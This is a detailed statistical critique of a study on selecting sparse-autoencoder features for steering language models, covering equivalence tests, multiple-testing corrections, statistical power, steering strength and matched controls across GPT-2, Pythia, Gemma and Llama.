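| Llama (128,000 features), full no-magnitude | −31% to −1% | no | no | undetermined |

These intervals are rough estimates calculated from the published p-values, as before, and Duan does not report them. They treat the messy group's average as exact. The last interval excludes zero only because it is a 90% interval, while Duan's two-sided test corresponds to a 95% interval.

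The selectors in the bottom two rows have weak verdicts but support different conclusions. The geometry-only selector in Gemma almost certainly makes no useful difference to collateral, so a researcher who wants cleaner features there should try something else. The main selector in the wider Llama dictionary could reduce collateral by almost a third or hardly at all, and more data is needed to tell which.

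Gemma's result is precise despite its small groups because its features differ so little in collateral that 10% of the average is more than two standard deviations. In the wider Llama dictionary, 10% is only about 0.3 standard deviations. According to Lakens's tables, an equivalence test with bounds of ±0.3 needs 191 observations per group for 80% power, even if the true effect is zero. With bounds of ±0.5 it needs 70, and with ±0.8 it needs 28. With 25 features per group, Duan had only about a 10% chance of ruling out effects beyond ±0.5.

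The conclusion also depends on the bounds, and the 10% above is only an illustration. The best bounds have a practical basis, such as the smallest reduction in side effects that users would notice. If nobody knows what that is, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to study reliably.

A third option, for replications, is to set the bound at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. In an example from Lakens, a study with 21 people per group found that people who had seen organic food made harsher moral judgements. A second team repeated it with about 90 people per group and found no significant effect. With the bound at 0.48 standard deviations, their equivalence test was significant (p = 0.004), so they could reject any effect that the original study had a reasonable chance of finding.

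### What a follow-up should fix

A follow-up to the 128,000-feature run should be large enough to be informative whether or not it finds a difference. About 200 features per group would give roughly 83% power to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. If there were no difference, the same sample would have about an 80% chance of showing that any effect lies within ±0.3. With 256 passages per feature, this requires steering the model on about 100,000 passages of 48 tokens, eight times as many as for Duan's clean and messy groups of 25. Planning for the observed difference of 0.5 would require only 66 features per group, but that would be too few if the first estimate was even moderately high.

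Duan also recommends larger screening pools, which can help in two ways. The researcher can put more features in each group, which makes the estimate more precise. Or they can keep the groups small and take only the most extreme predictions, which should make the true difference larger. The second approach needs fewer model runs, but it tests something different, which is how well the selector finds a few exceptional features. The researcher should choose between them before ranking any candidates.

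The selector should stay unchanged, with the weights from the original 300 features. Refitting it would test a new selector, and a success would be little evidence that the first result was real. The plan should also specify signed or absolute stability and a one-sided or two-sided test, since both choices would have changed the verdict the first time. If the main test combines the axes, the plan has to include the formula and an estimate of r from features outside the test. The new groups should exclude all features that Duan has already steered.

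## When a result is significant on one axis only

In the 128,000-feature run, Duan also tested a selector that uses only the direct-logit footprint. The features it predicted to be clean were more stable than those it predicted to be messy (0.258 against 0.210, p = 0.012). Collateral per effect hardly differed (0.249 against 0.265, p = 0.801). The verdict is therefore partial, and Duan describes the result as "a significant stability-only effect". A reader could take that phrase to mean any of these claims:

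- The selector improves stability.
- The selector has no effect on collateral.
- The selector improves stability more than it improves collateral.

The p-value of 0.012 is evidence only that the selector improves stability, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many other tests Duan ran. The p-value of 0.801 does not show that the selector has no effect on collateral. Under the same normal approximation as before, it implies that the clean feature had the lower collateral in about 52% of clean-messy pairs, with a 95% interval from roughly 36% to 68%. That interval includes both 50%, which would mean no effect, and 64%, the main selector's estimate in the same run. To show that the effect on collateral is negligible, a researcher would need an equivalence test with bounds fixed in advance. To show that the selector improves stability more than collateral, they would need to test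 the difference between the two effects, which neither p-value does.

### How often one axis succeeds by chance

Suppose a selector is useless on both axes, the axes are independent, and the researcher tests each at p < 0.05. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, while the chance of two is 0.05² = 0.25%. The risk of at least one false positive rises quickly with the number of tests:

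| Independent tests | At least one false positive | At least one in the favourable direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one selector, two axes) | 9.75% | 4.9% |
| 6 (the 128,000-feature run) | 26.5% | 14.1% |
| 18 (the main experiments) | 60.3% | 36.6% |

The two error columns explain why published figures for the same situation can differ by a factor of two. Drug trials face this problem when they measure several outcomes, called endpoints. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), an FDA guidance document, puts the error rate for two independent endpoints at about 5%, because it counts only false findings that a drug helps. An earlier draft gave about 10%, according to an article by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. That is the rate for errors in both directions.

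Correlated axes make a false positive on at least one axis less likely but a false positive on both more likely. If the two tests always agree, each of these chances is 5%.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for Duan's results as a whole. Eighteen tests of useless selectors would produce 0.9 significant results on average, but Duan found eight, all in favour of the predicted-clean group. However, we can't tell from this count which of the eight are real.

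### Either axis or both axes

A researcher can count a selector as successful if it improves either axis, or only if it improves both. The two rules test different null hypotheses.

Under an either-axis rule, the null hypothesis is that the selector affects neither axis, and one significant result is enough to reject it. Statisticians call this a *union–intersection test*. The FDA's example is a burn drug that might speed up wound closure or reduce scarring, either of which would be worthwhile. Because the drug has two chances to succeed, each test needs a stricter threshold.

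Under a both-axes rule, the null hypothesis is that at least one axis is unaffected, and the researcher rejects it only if both tests are significant. This is an *intersection–union test*. In the FDA's migraine example, one way to show that a drug works is to require that more patients are free of pain after two hours and that more are free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. The agency calls such outcomes co-primary endpoints. Each test can keep the ordinary significance threshold because one significant result is not enough to reject the null hypothesis.

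The 0.25% error rate for a both-axes rule applies only when the selector has no effect on either axis. If it improves one axis enough that the test almost always detects the improvement, a false positive on the other axis will produce a false strong verdict. The chance of that false positive is 5%, or 2.5% if only improvements count.

This matters for GPT-2, the only model with a strong verdict. Duan tested a main selector in four models. If the selector truly improved one axis in each model and had no effect on the other, the chance of at least one false strong verdict would be up to 1 − 0.975⁴, or 9.6%. This is plausible, since the other three models each have a clear result on one axis. GPT-2's strong verdict depends on its collateral result (p = 0.020), and a false positive there would not be very surprising.

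Requiring significance on both axes lowers power. The FDA calculates that a trial with 80% power on each of two independent endpoints has only 64% power to succeed on both, and recommends about 90% on each to keep the joint power above 80%. It rejects proposals to compensate by relaxing the threshold for each endpoint to 0.06 or 0.07, because this would weaken the evidence on outcomes that are all critical.

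For steering, whether to require improvement on both axes or accept it on either depends on what the selector is for. A developer who wants to steer a deployed model needs features that work consistently without changing other behaviour, so requiring both makes sense. A researcher who only wants a shortlist for further testing could accept either. Duan's labels use both rules. A "strong" verdict follows the both-axes rule and needs no correction for testing two axes. "Partial or better" follows the either-axis rule, so it needs that correction.

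Researchers can also avoid a correction by ranking the axes in advance. They test the more important axis at 0.05, and test the other only if the first result is significant. For the direct-logit result, stability is significant if it is tested first, but only exploratory if collateral is tested first, because testing then stops at collateral's p = 0.801. In the first Llama run, putting stability first would have stopped the main selector's test at p = 0.277, so its collateral p-value of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ could not have counted as confirmatory.

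A composite such as Duan's Q also needs only one test, but the result can mislead if its parts differ in importance. The FDA describes a kidney trial, RENAAL, whose main outcome was the first occurrence of kidney failure, death or a doubling of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Doubled creatinine accounted for 52% of first events and death for 29%, so a drug could have changed the total mostly through its effect on creatinine. The agency therefore wants trials to report every component, and a study that tests Q should also report stability and collateral separately.

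### Correcting for several tests

The Holm procedure limits the familywise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive in a stated set of tests. For m tests at the 5% level, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m.
3. If it is below that threshold, compare the next with 0.05/(m − 1), then 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
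4. Stop at the first p-value that misses its threshold. That result and all those with larger p-values are not significant.

An equivalent method is to multiply each p-value by the number of tests not yet passed and compare the product with 0.05. The direct-logit selector has two tests, so its stability p-value of 0.012 is adjusted to 0.024 and passes. One test then remains, so the collateral p-value stays at 0.801 and fails.

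But the 128,000-feature run tested three selectors on the two main axes, which makes six tests. The threshold is therefore 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, and the smallest p-value is still 0.012. Its adjusted value is 0.072, so no result in the run is significant after correction.

Whether to correct for two tests or six depends on why a researcher is discussing the direct-logit selector. Duan's main selector for Llama was the full no-magnitude set, and the direct-logit selector attracts attention because it did best of the three. The correction should therefore cover all six tests, which gives an adjusted value of 0.072. Correcting only for the two axes would be right if Duan had named direct-logit as the main selector for this run, and it would be right in a follow-up study that names it beforehand.

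The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has a looser aim. It limits the false discovery rate, which Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, write as

FDR = E[ |N ∩ R| / max(|R|, 1) ]

Here R is the set of results declared significant, N is the set of tests where the null hypothesis is true, and E is the average over repetitions of the study. The procedure again sorts the p-values, but compares the k-th smallest with 0.05k/m. It finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold and declares the k smallest p-values significant, including any that are above their own thresholds.

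These are the two procedures applied to the eight tests of Duan's main selectors:

| Rank | Test | p | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pythia, stability | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | GPT-2, stability | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | Llama, collateral | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | Gemma, collateral | 0.0018 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | GPT-2, collateral | 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
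| 6 | Gemma, stability | 0.125 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | Llama, stability | 0.277 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | Pythia, collateral | 0.620 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Four results are significant under Holm correction and five under Benjamini–Hochberg. Only GPT-2's collateral result differs, with adjusted p-values of 0.079 and 0.032 respectively.

Duan also corrected over all 18 tests in the main experiments. The same five results remain significant under both procedures: the top four in the table and the stability result for Pythia's direct-logit selector. Three of the eight results that were significant before correction lose significance: collateral for GPT-2 (Benjamini–Hochberg adjusted p = 0.059), stability for Pythia's geometry-only selector (0.072) and collateral for Llama's geometry-only selector (0.089).

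If the verdicts used corrected p-values, GPT-2's verdict would fall from strong to partial under three of the four corrections. With a correction over all 18 tests, the geometry-only verdicts in Pythia and Llama would fall from partial to weak. The partial verdicts for the main selectors in Pythia, Gemma and Llama would stay the same under every correction. Duan presents the corrections as robustness checks and keeps the original verdicts, which is consistent with a rule stated in raw p-values.

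Duan's table of corrections omits the 128,000-feature run. Adding its six tests to the other 18 gives the direct-logit stability result a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.23, as one would expect with 24 tests. Oddly, the result becomes significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, where its adjusted p-value falls from 0.072 over its own six tests to 0.048 over all 24.

The result's threshold rises from 0.05/6 to 0.05 × 6/24 because five much stronger results from other experiments now rank above it. The false discovery rate is an average over everything declared significant, so a procedure that controls it can accept a doubtful result alongside a few nearly certain ones. A researcher who reports the doubtful result alone cannot claim that its chance of being false is only 5%. The plan therefore has to specify the set of tests, even when the procedure tolerates some false positives.

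Both kinds of error control reduce statistical power. Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used AI agents to look for patterns in other models' outputs, such as longer recipes in French than in English. The researchers retested each claimed pattern on new queries and estimated that agents relying on their own judgement instead of a statistical test had false discovery rates of roughly 40% to 95%. A correction called e-BH brought the rates down to around the 10% target but also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

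The e-BH method remains valid however the tests depend on one another. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, and Duan does not report how the axes are related. A basic version of e-BH turns each p-value into an *e-value*, e = κp^(κ−1), where the researcher fixes κ between 0 and 1 in advance and larger e-values are stronger evidence. To call k of m results significant, it requires the k-th largest e-value to be at least m/(0.05k). With κ = 0.5, only the stability results for Pythia and GPT-2 would remain significant among the eight main tests. Llama's collateral result narrowly misses, with an e-value of 43 against a threshold of 53. Protecting against every possible dependence makes real effects harder to detect, and these tests may not need that much protection, since results from different models come from separate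 features.

### One significant axis when both effects are real

Corrections address false positives, but a one-axis result can also arise from a false negative. In Duan's groups of 25, the test has about 41% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. Suppose a selector truly improves both axes by that amount and the axes are independent. The probability of significance on exactly one axis is

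2 × 0.41 × 0.59 = 48%

A partial verdict is therefore the likeliest outcome for a selector that works equally well on both axes, ahead of a weak one (35%) and a strong one (17%). Other effect sizes give different proportions:

| True difference on each axis (standard deviations) | Power on each axis | Both significant | Exactly one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18% | 3% | 30% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 17% | 48% | 35% |
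| 0.8 | 79% | 62% | 33% | 4% |
| 1.0 | 93% | 86% | 13% | under 1% |

If the tests on the two axes are independent and have the same power, exactly one significant result is the most likely outcome when that power is between one third and two thirds. Studies with small groups often have power in that range.

A partial verdict is also common when only one effect is real. If the selector improves one axis by half a standard deviation and leaves the other unchanged, exactly one test is significant about 42% of the time, compared with 48% when both effects are real. A partial verdict alone therefore barely helps distinguish a selector that works on one axis from one that works on both. It is some evidence that the selector works on at least one axis, because a selector that works on neither would produce exactly one significant result only 9.5% of the time.

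Correlation between the axes makes split results less common. If the two test statistics have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of exactly one significant result falls from 48% to about 32%, and the most likely outcome becomes no significant result on either axis, at 43%.

Duan found improvements on different axes in different models and concluded that the axis that improves depends on the model and dictionary. Low power could produce some of that pattern even if the selectors worked equally well everywhere, because chance would decide which axis reached significance. But low power does not easily explain the results for Pythia, where the stability result is very strong and the collateral result is close to nothing. Researchers have to compare effect sizes to tell these explanations apart.

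### Comparing the axes directly

Gelman (2005) criticized a mistake he had seen in a political scientist's talk and a psychologist's paper. The researcher finds one significant effect and one non-significant effect, then explains why the effects differ without testing whether they do. Gelman and Hal Stern developed the argument in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006).

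Suppose two effects are 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so the data give little reason to think that the first effect is larger.

P-values make the difference between two axes look bigger than it is. Gelman (2016), in *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses*, compares p = 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, with p = 0.005, which most would find convincing. The effects are 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero, so the difference between them is 1.5, with a standard error of 1.4. His later post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that two runs of the same experiment could easily produce p = 0.2 and p = 0.005.

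The same calculation works for two axes of one study, if the effects are on a common scale. Stability and collateral have different units, so it makes no sense to ask whether a gain of 0.048 in stability is larger than a reduction of 0.016 in collateral. The share of clean-messy pairs in which the clean feature does better has the same meaning on both axes. When both tests use the same features, it also has about the same standard error on both, and the comparison reduces to

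z = (z_A − z_B) / √(2 − 2r)

where z_A and z_B are the results on the two axes in standard errors, positive when the clean group does better, and r is the correlation between them. The table assumes r = 0. All figures are estimates from the published p-values, and Duan does not report this comparison.

| Model and selector | Pairs won on stability | Pairs won on collateral | Difference (standard errors) | p for the difference |
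|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, full no-magnitude | 93% | 54% | 3.7 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma, full no-magnitude | 37% | 76% | 3.3 | 0.001 |
| Llama (32,000), full no-magnitude | 59% | 82% | 1.9 | 0.053 |
| GPT-2, geometry only | 84% | 67% | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| Llama (128,000), direct-logit only | 71% | 52% | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| Pythia, geometry only | 67% | 62% | 0.5 | 0.65 |

In Pythia, the main selector clearly improves stability more than it improves collateral. Gemma's result also supports a difference between the axes, partly because the clean features did worse than the messy ones on stability. But the Gemma result depends on using absolute stability. On signed stability, the clean features did better in about 66% of pairs, and the difference between the axes shrinks to 0.8 standard errors.

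The first Llama run is borderline. The data do not show that the direct-logit selector in the wider dictionary favours stability, so "stability-only" describes which test was significant, not what the selector does. Pythia's geometry-only and full no-magnitude selectors both have the verdict "partial—stability only", but the geometry-only selector's effects on the two axes are almost the same size.

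The missing correlation, r, affects some of these conclusions more than others. If r is positive, the estimates on the two axes tend to rise and fall together, so their difference is more precise. The direct-logit difference would be significant if r were above about 0.34, and the difference for the first Llama run would be significant if r were above about 0.03. The differences for Pythia's and Gemma's main selectors are significant whatever r is.

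The calculation also assumes that the ranks differ in the same direction as the published averages, and uses the standard error that applies when there is no effect. That standard error is too large when one group ranks higher in nearly every pair, as in Pythia, so the evidence there is probably stronger than the table suggests.

A bootstrap over features would avoid most of these assumptions. For groups of 25, it would work like this:

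1. Draw 25 clean features at random from the clean group, allowing repeats, and do the same for the messy group. Keep each feature's stability and collateral scores together.
2. Calculate the share of pairs that the clean features win on each axis, and subtract one share from the other.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The researcher should resample features, not passages, because the feature is the unit of analysis. Each resampled feature keeps both its scores, so the bootstrap accounts for their correlation without a separate estimate of r. If the interval for the difference between the two effects excludes zero, the data support a larger effect on one axis than on the other. With groups this small, the interval is still approximate.

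The bootstrap requires every feature's scores, which the paper does not list. Duan's repository contains scripts for regenerating them, so another researcher could run this analysis after repeating the steering experiment.

Showing that a selector favours one axis also takes more data than showing that it improves that axis. Even if the clean features win exactly half the pairs on collateral, the stability result has to reach about p = 0.006 before the difference is significant, assuming r = 0. If the true effects are half a standard deviation on one axis and zero on the other, groups of 25 features give 41% power to detect the effect on the first axis but only about 23% power to detect the difference between axes. For 80% power, the comparison needs about 132 features per group, twice as many as the single-axis test. If the smaller effect is half the larger one instead of zero, the comparison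 needs about 530 per group.

### Comparing selectors and dictionaries

Duan writes that the benefit of screening in the wider dictionary "shifts toward a direct-logit stability-only effect". The verdicts did change in that way when the dictionary grew from 32,000 to 128,000 features. The main selector went from partial to weak, and the direct-logit selector went from weak to partial. But a change of verdict is another comparison between a significant result and a non-significant one, which doesn't by itself show that the effect shifted.

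Each comparison below concerns a single measure, so it can use the original units. The standard errors again come from the published p-values, and the calculation treats the results as independent.

| Comparison | Effects | Difference | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability in the wider dictionary: direct-logit or main selector | +0.048 and +0.038 | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.73 |
| Stability with the direct-logit selector: wider or narrower dictionary | +0.048 and +0.015 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.11 |
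| Collateral with the main selector: narrower or wider dictionary | −0.072 and −0.046 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.43 |

None of the differences is significant. In the wider dictionary, the two selectors improved stability by nearly the same amount, although one p-value was 0.012 and the other 0.081. Their groups probably share some features, as they did in Pythia, which would make the comparison more precise than the table shows. But even with a correlation of 0.9 between the two estimates, the difference would be only about one standard error. The data don't justify preferring the direct-logit selector for stability.

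For collateral with the main selector, the 95% interval for the change in benefit from the original dictionary to the wider one runs from −0.09 to +0.04. Since the original benefit was 0.072, the wider dictionary could have removed it completely or increased it by half. The result therefore doesn't show whether dictionary width matters.

If the true change were the observed 0.026, a study would need about 310 features per group in each dictionary to detect it with 80% power. A follow-up with 200 features per group would be large enough to settle whether the selector works in the wider dictionary, but too small to establish whether it works less well there than in the narrower one.

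## Strength, metrics and controls that can create or hide a one-axis effect

In Pythia, the main selector improved stability far more than it improved collateral, and chance probably doesn't explain the gap. But the gap could still come from the design of the comparison. For example, steering may have affected one group's outputs more strongly than the other's, or the metric may depend on steering strength. A larger study with the same design would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't rule out these explanations.

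### Equal pushes with unequal effects

Duan could match the clean and messy groups only on predicted effect size. These are the sizes measured after steering:

| Model (main selector) | Clean | Messy | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 3.52 | 3.80 | −8% | 0.118 |
| Pythia-70M | 37.6 | 32.9 | +14% | 0.002 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 34.2 | 33.7 | +2% | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32,000 features) | 12.82 | 12.85 | −0.2% | 0.742 |

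Duan counts two groups as balanced if their effect sizes do not differ significantly. By that standard, GPT-2 is balanced even though its difference is 8%, and Gemma is unbalanced even though its difference is only 2%. The size of an imbalance matters more than its p-value, and by size only Llama and Gemma are close to balanced.

In GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, the decoder directions that Duan sampled all have the same length, so α = 1.0 moved every activation the same distance. Pythia's imbalance arose because its later layers responded more to the clean features, not because steering pushed those features harder. In Llama, the lengths vary, with a standard deviation of 26% of the mean. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found lengths from 0.87 to 2.14 among 40 features from the same family of Llama SAEs, so the same coefficient can push one feature 2.5 times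 as far as another. Yet Llama's groups had almost identical effects, probably because a direction's length predicts its effect well there (a correlation of 0.73), which made the matching accurate. Researchers who report only α therefore leave out how far steering moved the activation and how much the output changed.

The larger effects probably don't explain why Pythia's clean features were more stable. When Duan quadrupled the steering strength in GPT-2, the clean group's stability rose only from 0.6029 to 0.6036. In the first stage, he removed the part of each feature's stability that its effect size and natural activation could explain, then predicted the remainder. The correlation for Pythia fell from 0.59 to 0.49, so most of the predictable variation in stability had another source. The correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.29 for absolute stability in Llama, and from 0.40 to 0.24 for signed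 stability in Gemma. Duan does not report the same adjustment for the held-out groups.

### Dividing by the effect

The imbalance is a bigger problem for collateral, because the metric divides by effect size. In Pythia, the averages work out as follows:

clean: 25.9 disturbed features / 37.6 = 0.69

messy: 23.3 disturbed features / 32.9 = 0.71

The clean features disturbed 11% more panel features than the messy ones but changed the output 14% more, so their ratio of disturbance to output change is about 3% lower. (Duan's published ratios, 0.682 and 0.707, differ slightly because he computed a ratio for each feature before averaging.) Neither the count (p = 0.086) nor the ratio (p = 0.62) differs significantly between the groups. Which measure matters depends on the user. Someone who steers every feature at α = 1.0 should expect slightly more disturbance from the clean group, even though its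 ratio is lower. In Llama, both groups changed the output equally, and the count and the ratio are both lower for the clean group, which disturbed roughly 2.7 features compared with 3.6 for the messy group.

Dividing by effect size would make the groups comparable if disturbance grew in proportion to the effect. It need not, because the metric counts only the panel features that change by more than 0.05. Suppose that steering a feature at α = 0.5 changes two panel features by 0.06 and eight by 0.03, and that every change doubles when α doubles:

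| α | Size of effect | Panel features above 0.05 | Collateral per effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |

The ratio rises while panel features are crossing the threshold and falls once they have all crossed it. Similarly, in GPT-2 the clean group's ratio rose from 0.76 at α = 0.5 to 1.71 at α = 1.0, so if the effect doubled, the number of disturbed features grew to about 4.5 times as many. By α = 2.0 the ratio had stopped rising.

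The metric can therefore make the group with the larger effects look worse or better, depending on the strength. If Pythia at α = 1.0 is still in the rising part of the curve, the division may have hidden a real reduction in collateral. If it is in the falling part, the division made the clean group look too good. Duan varied the strength only in GPT-2, so the data do not show which part of the curve Pythia is in.

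A researcher can avoid the ratio by adjusting the strength for each feature. If effects grow in proportion to α, a feature with effect E at α = 1.0 reaches a common target E* at

α = E*/E

Pythia's clean group would need an α of about 0.87 to match the messy group's average effect. The researcher should choose these strengths on separate passages, check on the test passages that the effects match, and then compare the raw counts.

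### How strength changes the verdict

Duan also tested GPT-2's clean and messy groups at three strengths. The last column converts the collateral p-values into shares of clean-messy pairs, as in earlier sections:

| α | p for stability | p for collateral per effect | Pairs in which the clean feature has lower collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% |
| 1.0 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 75% |
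| 2.0 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.20 | 59% |

Under the decision rule, the same features get a strong verdict at the two lower strengths and a partial one at the highest. The decline in the collateral advantage is probably real. The drop from 81% to 59% is about 2.1 standard errors if the measurements are independent, and more if they are positively correlated, as repeated measurements of the same features usually are. The drop between α = 1.0 and 2.0 is less certain, at about 1.5 standard errors before allowing for that correlation.

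The sweep's figures for α = 1.0 do not match the main experiment's. Duan describes the sweep as using the same features, but the clean group's collateral per effect is 1.71 in the sweep and 3.49 in the main results, and he does not explain the difference. Different passages could account for the small change in stability (0.603 against 0.610), but probably not for halving the collateral. A smaller panel or a higher threshold could, though this is a guess. The sweep's p-value of 0.00057 would remain significant under all four corrections for multiple tests, while the main experiment's 0.020 does so under only one, so the evidence for the study's only strong verdict depends on a setting that Duan does not document.

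All the main results also come from gentle steering. Duan used KL divergence, which is zero when distributions are identical, to measure how far steering moved the next-token probabilities. The average was 0.007 in Pythia and about 0.001 in Gemma. A divergence of 0.001 is roughly the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 52% of the time. Developers who steer a model to change its behaviour usually need a larger shift, and the collateral advantage may fade at higher strengths, as it did in GPT-2.

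The relative strength of α = 1.0 also differs between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that the activations they steered had an average length of 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A vector of length 1 is therefore about 0.1% of the activation's length in Gemma and 3% in Llama. They used instruction-tuned versions and different layers from Duan, but the gap is large enough to matter for any comparison between the two models. They scaled their coefficients to these lengths, up to 400 in Gemma and 10 in Llama.

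Published coefficients can be hard to compare even for the same SAE. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, Khan and colleagues needed coefficients between 2 and 10 to raise refusals by 10 percentage points, and a coefficient of 1 was not enough for any feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used coefficients in the hundreds at the same layer. The studies measured different behaviours, but a gap this large suggests they also scaled the steering vector differently.

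### Clean features compared with random ones

A clean-messy comparison alone cannot show whether the selector found unusually good features or unusually bad ones. In Gemma, collateral per effect was 0.433 for the clean group, 0.434 for the random controls and 0.450 for the messy group. The messy features were significantly worse than the controls (p = 0.003) but the clean ones were not measurably better (p = 0.415), so the selector was useful only for identifying features to avoid.

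The other models show different patterns. These shares are again estimates from the published p-values, and they assume that the controls lie between the other two groups:

| Model and axis | Clean feature beats control | Control beats messy feature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, stability | 71% | 68% |
| GPT-2, collateral | 63% | 56% |
| Pythia, stability | 90% | 61% |
| Gemma, collateral | 57% | 74% |

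Pythia's selector mostly found unusually stable features, while GPT-2's worked about equally well at both ends. The asymmetry in Gemma is uncertain because the difference between 57% and 74% is only about 1.2 standard errors, compared with about 2.2 for the difference between 90% and 61% in Pythia. Duan publishes no averages for Llama's controls, so his figures do not show which end produced its reduction in collateral.

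For Gemma, the uncertainty makes little practical difference, because a rough 95% interval for the clean group's collateral runs from 3% below the controls' to 2% above it. A developer who wants fewer side effects would gain almost nothing by using the selector's top-ranked features, but could benefit from excluding the bottom-ranked ones. The result is different on the signed stability axis, where Gemma's clean features beat the controls (0.096 against 0.071, p = 0.006) and the messy ones did not differ from them significantly.

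Duan drew the controls after removing the clean and messy groups from the shortlist, so they represent its middle and are not quite a random sample. If each of those groups made up a quarter of Gemma's shortlist, features picked at random from the whole list would average about 0.438, and the clean group would be about 1% better. A follow-up should draw the controls before ranking anything, since researchers without a selector would choose from the full list.

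### An axis that the predictors cannot rank

Gemma's failure on absolute stability was foreseeable from its first-stage correlation of 0.028. If a researcher picks the top and bottom quarters of a shortlist using predictions that weak, their true scores should differ by about

2 × 1.27 × 0.028 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

where 1.27 is the average of the top quarter of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. With 25 features per group, the Mann–Whitney test would detect that difference about 6% of the time, barely more often than it gives a false positive. Reaching 80% power would take more than 3,000 features per group.

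The way Duan built the selector makes a one-axis result even more likely. With a fixed penalty, ridge regression is linear in the outcome, so a regression trained on the composite Q gives the same ranking as two separate regressions:

predicted Q = predicted stability − predicted collateral

Here both terms are scaled as they are in Q. When the stability term contains almost no information, the useful part of the ranking comes from collateral. Gemma's selector was therefore mainly a collateral selector, and its partial verdict provides little evidence about whether features that are clean on one axis tend to be clean on the other.

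Stability in Gemma may still be predictable despite this result. The other sets of predictors Duan tried also did badly on absolute stability, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.12, but the main set did predict the signed version. A researcher who sees such a result in the first stage can still change the metric or the predictors, or drop the axis, because no held-out feature has been steered yet. If the researcher keeps the axis, the plan should say that they expect no effect on it.

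Gemma's effects also share little common direction. If the effects on n passages were all the same size and perpendicular to one another, each would have a cosine of 1/√n with their average. For 256 passages, that gives a signed stability of 0.0625 even though the effects have nothing in common. Gemma's clean and messy groups scored 0.096 and 0.077. Because this value depends on n, scores from different numbers of passages are not directly comparable, especially when stability is low.

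### Features, passages and prompts

Small differences in stability might seem to call for more passages, but extra passages help only up to a point. For a group of F features, each tested on P passages, the sampling variance of the group's average is approximately

σ_f²/F + σ_p²/(F × P)

where σ_f is the spread of true scores between features, and σ_p is the spread between passages for one feature. Adding passages reduces only the second term, which is usually small already.

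In Llama's 128,000-feature run, the features' stability scores varied by about 0.078 within a group. With 25 features per group, the standard error of the clean-messy difference is 0.022. If the cosines for a single feature vary by 0.3 from passage to passage, doubling the passages from 256 to 512 lowers the standard error by less than 2%, while doubling the features takes the same number of model runs and lowers it by 29%.

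Treating all 6,400 outputs in each group as independent would shrink the standard error to 0.0055 and put the observed difference about 7 standard errors from zero instead of 1.75. The mistake can also create a false one-axis result by making only one axis significant, because it exaggerates the evidence most on the axis where variation between features is largest relative to variation between passages.

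For a claim about a single feature, the prompts are the unit of analysis. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen generated 12 completions for each of eight prompts about a model's identity and found that 87.5% of the 96 completions contained a disclaimer such as "as an AI". Treating the completions as independent gives a 95% interval of 79.4% to 92.7%. When the researchers resampled whole prompts instead, the interval widened to 77.1% to 96.9%. By a rough calculation, the 96 completions carried about as much information as 43 independent ones.

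### Controls matched for strength

Random features are a suitable control for the claim that a selector picks better features than chance. A researcher who claims that a particular direction causes an effect also has to rule out that a push of the same size in any direction would have the same effect. The usual control is a random direction with the same norm, or length.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran this control on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They suppressed three features together, labeled as related to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. The model then sometimes answered unrelated requests with a template full of meaningless codes, such as a soup recipe with no real ingredients. They compared this with 50 random directions, at a strength that changed the activation's length and angle by nearly the same amount. The codes appeared in 7 of 72 completions with the three features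 suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions.

Suppressing any three meaningful features might still have had the same effect, so the researchers tried five other sets of three, matched on combined length and on how nearly perpendicular the directions were. None of the 360 completions from these sets contained the codes. But the sets made the model degenerate, for example by repeating a word, in 8% to 54% of completions, compared with 4% for the original three. The original set was therefore more damaging on one measure and less damaging on the other, so a study that recorded only one could have reported either result, depending on which it recorded.

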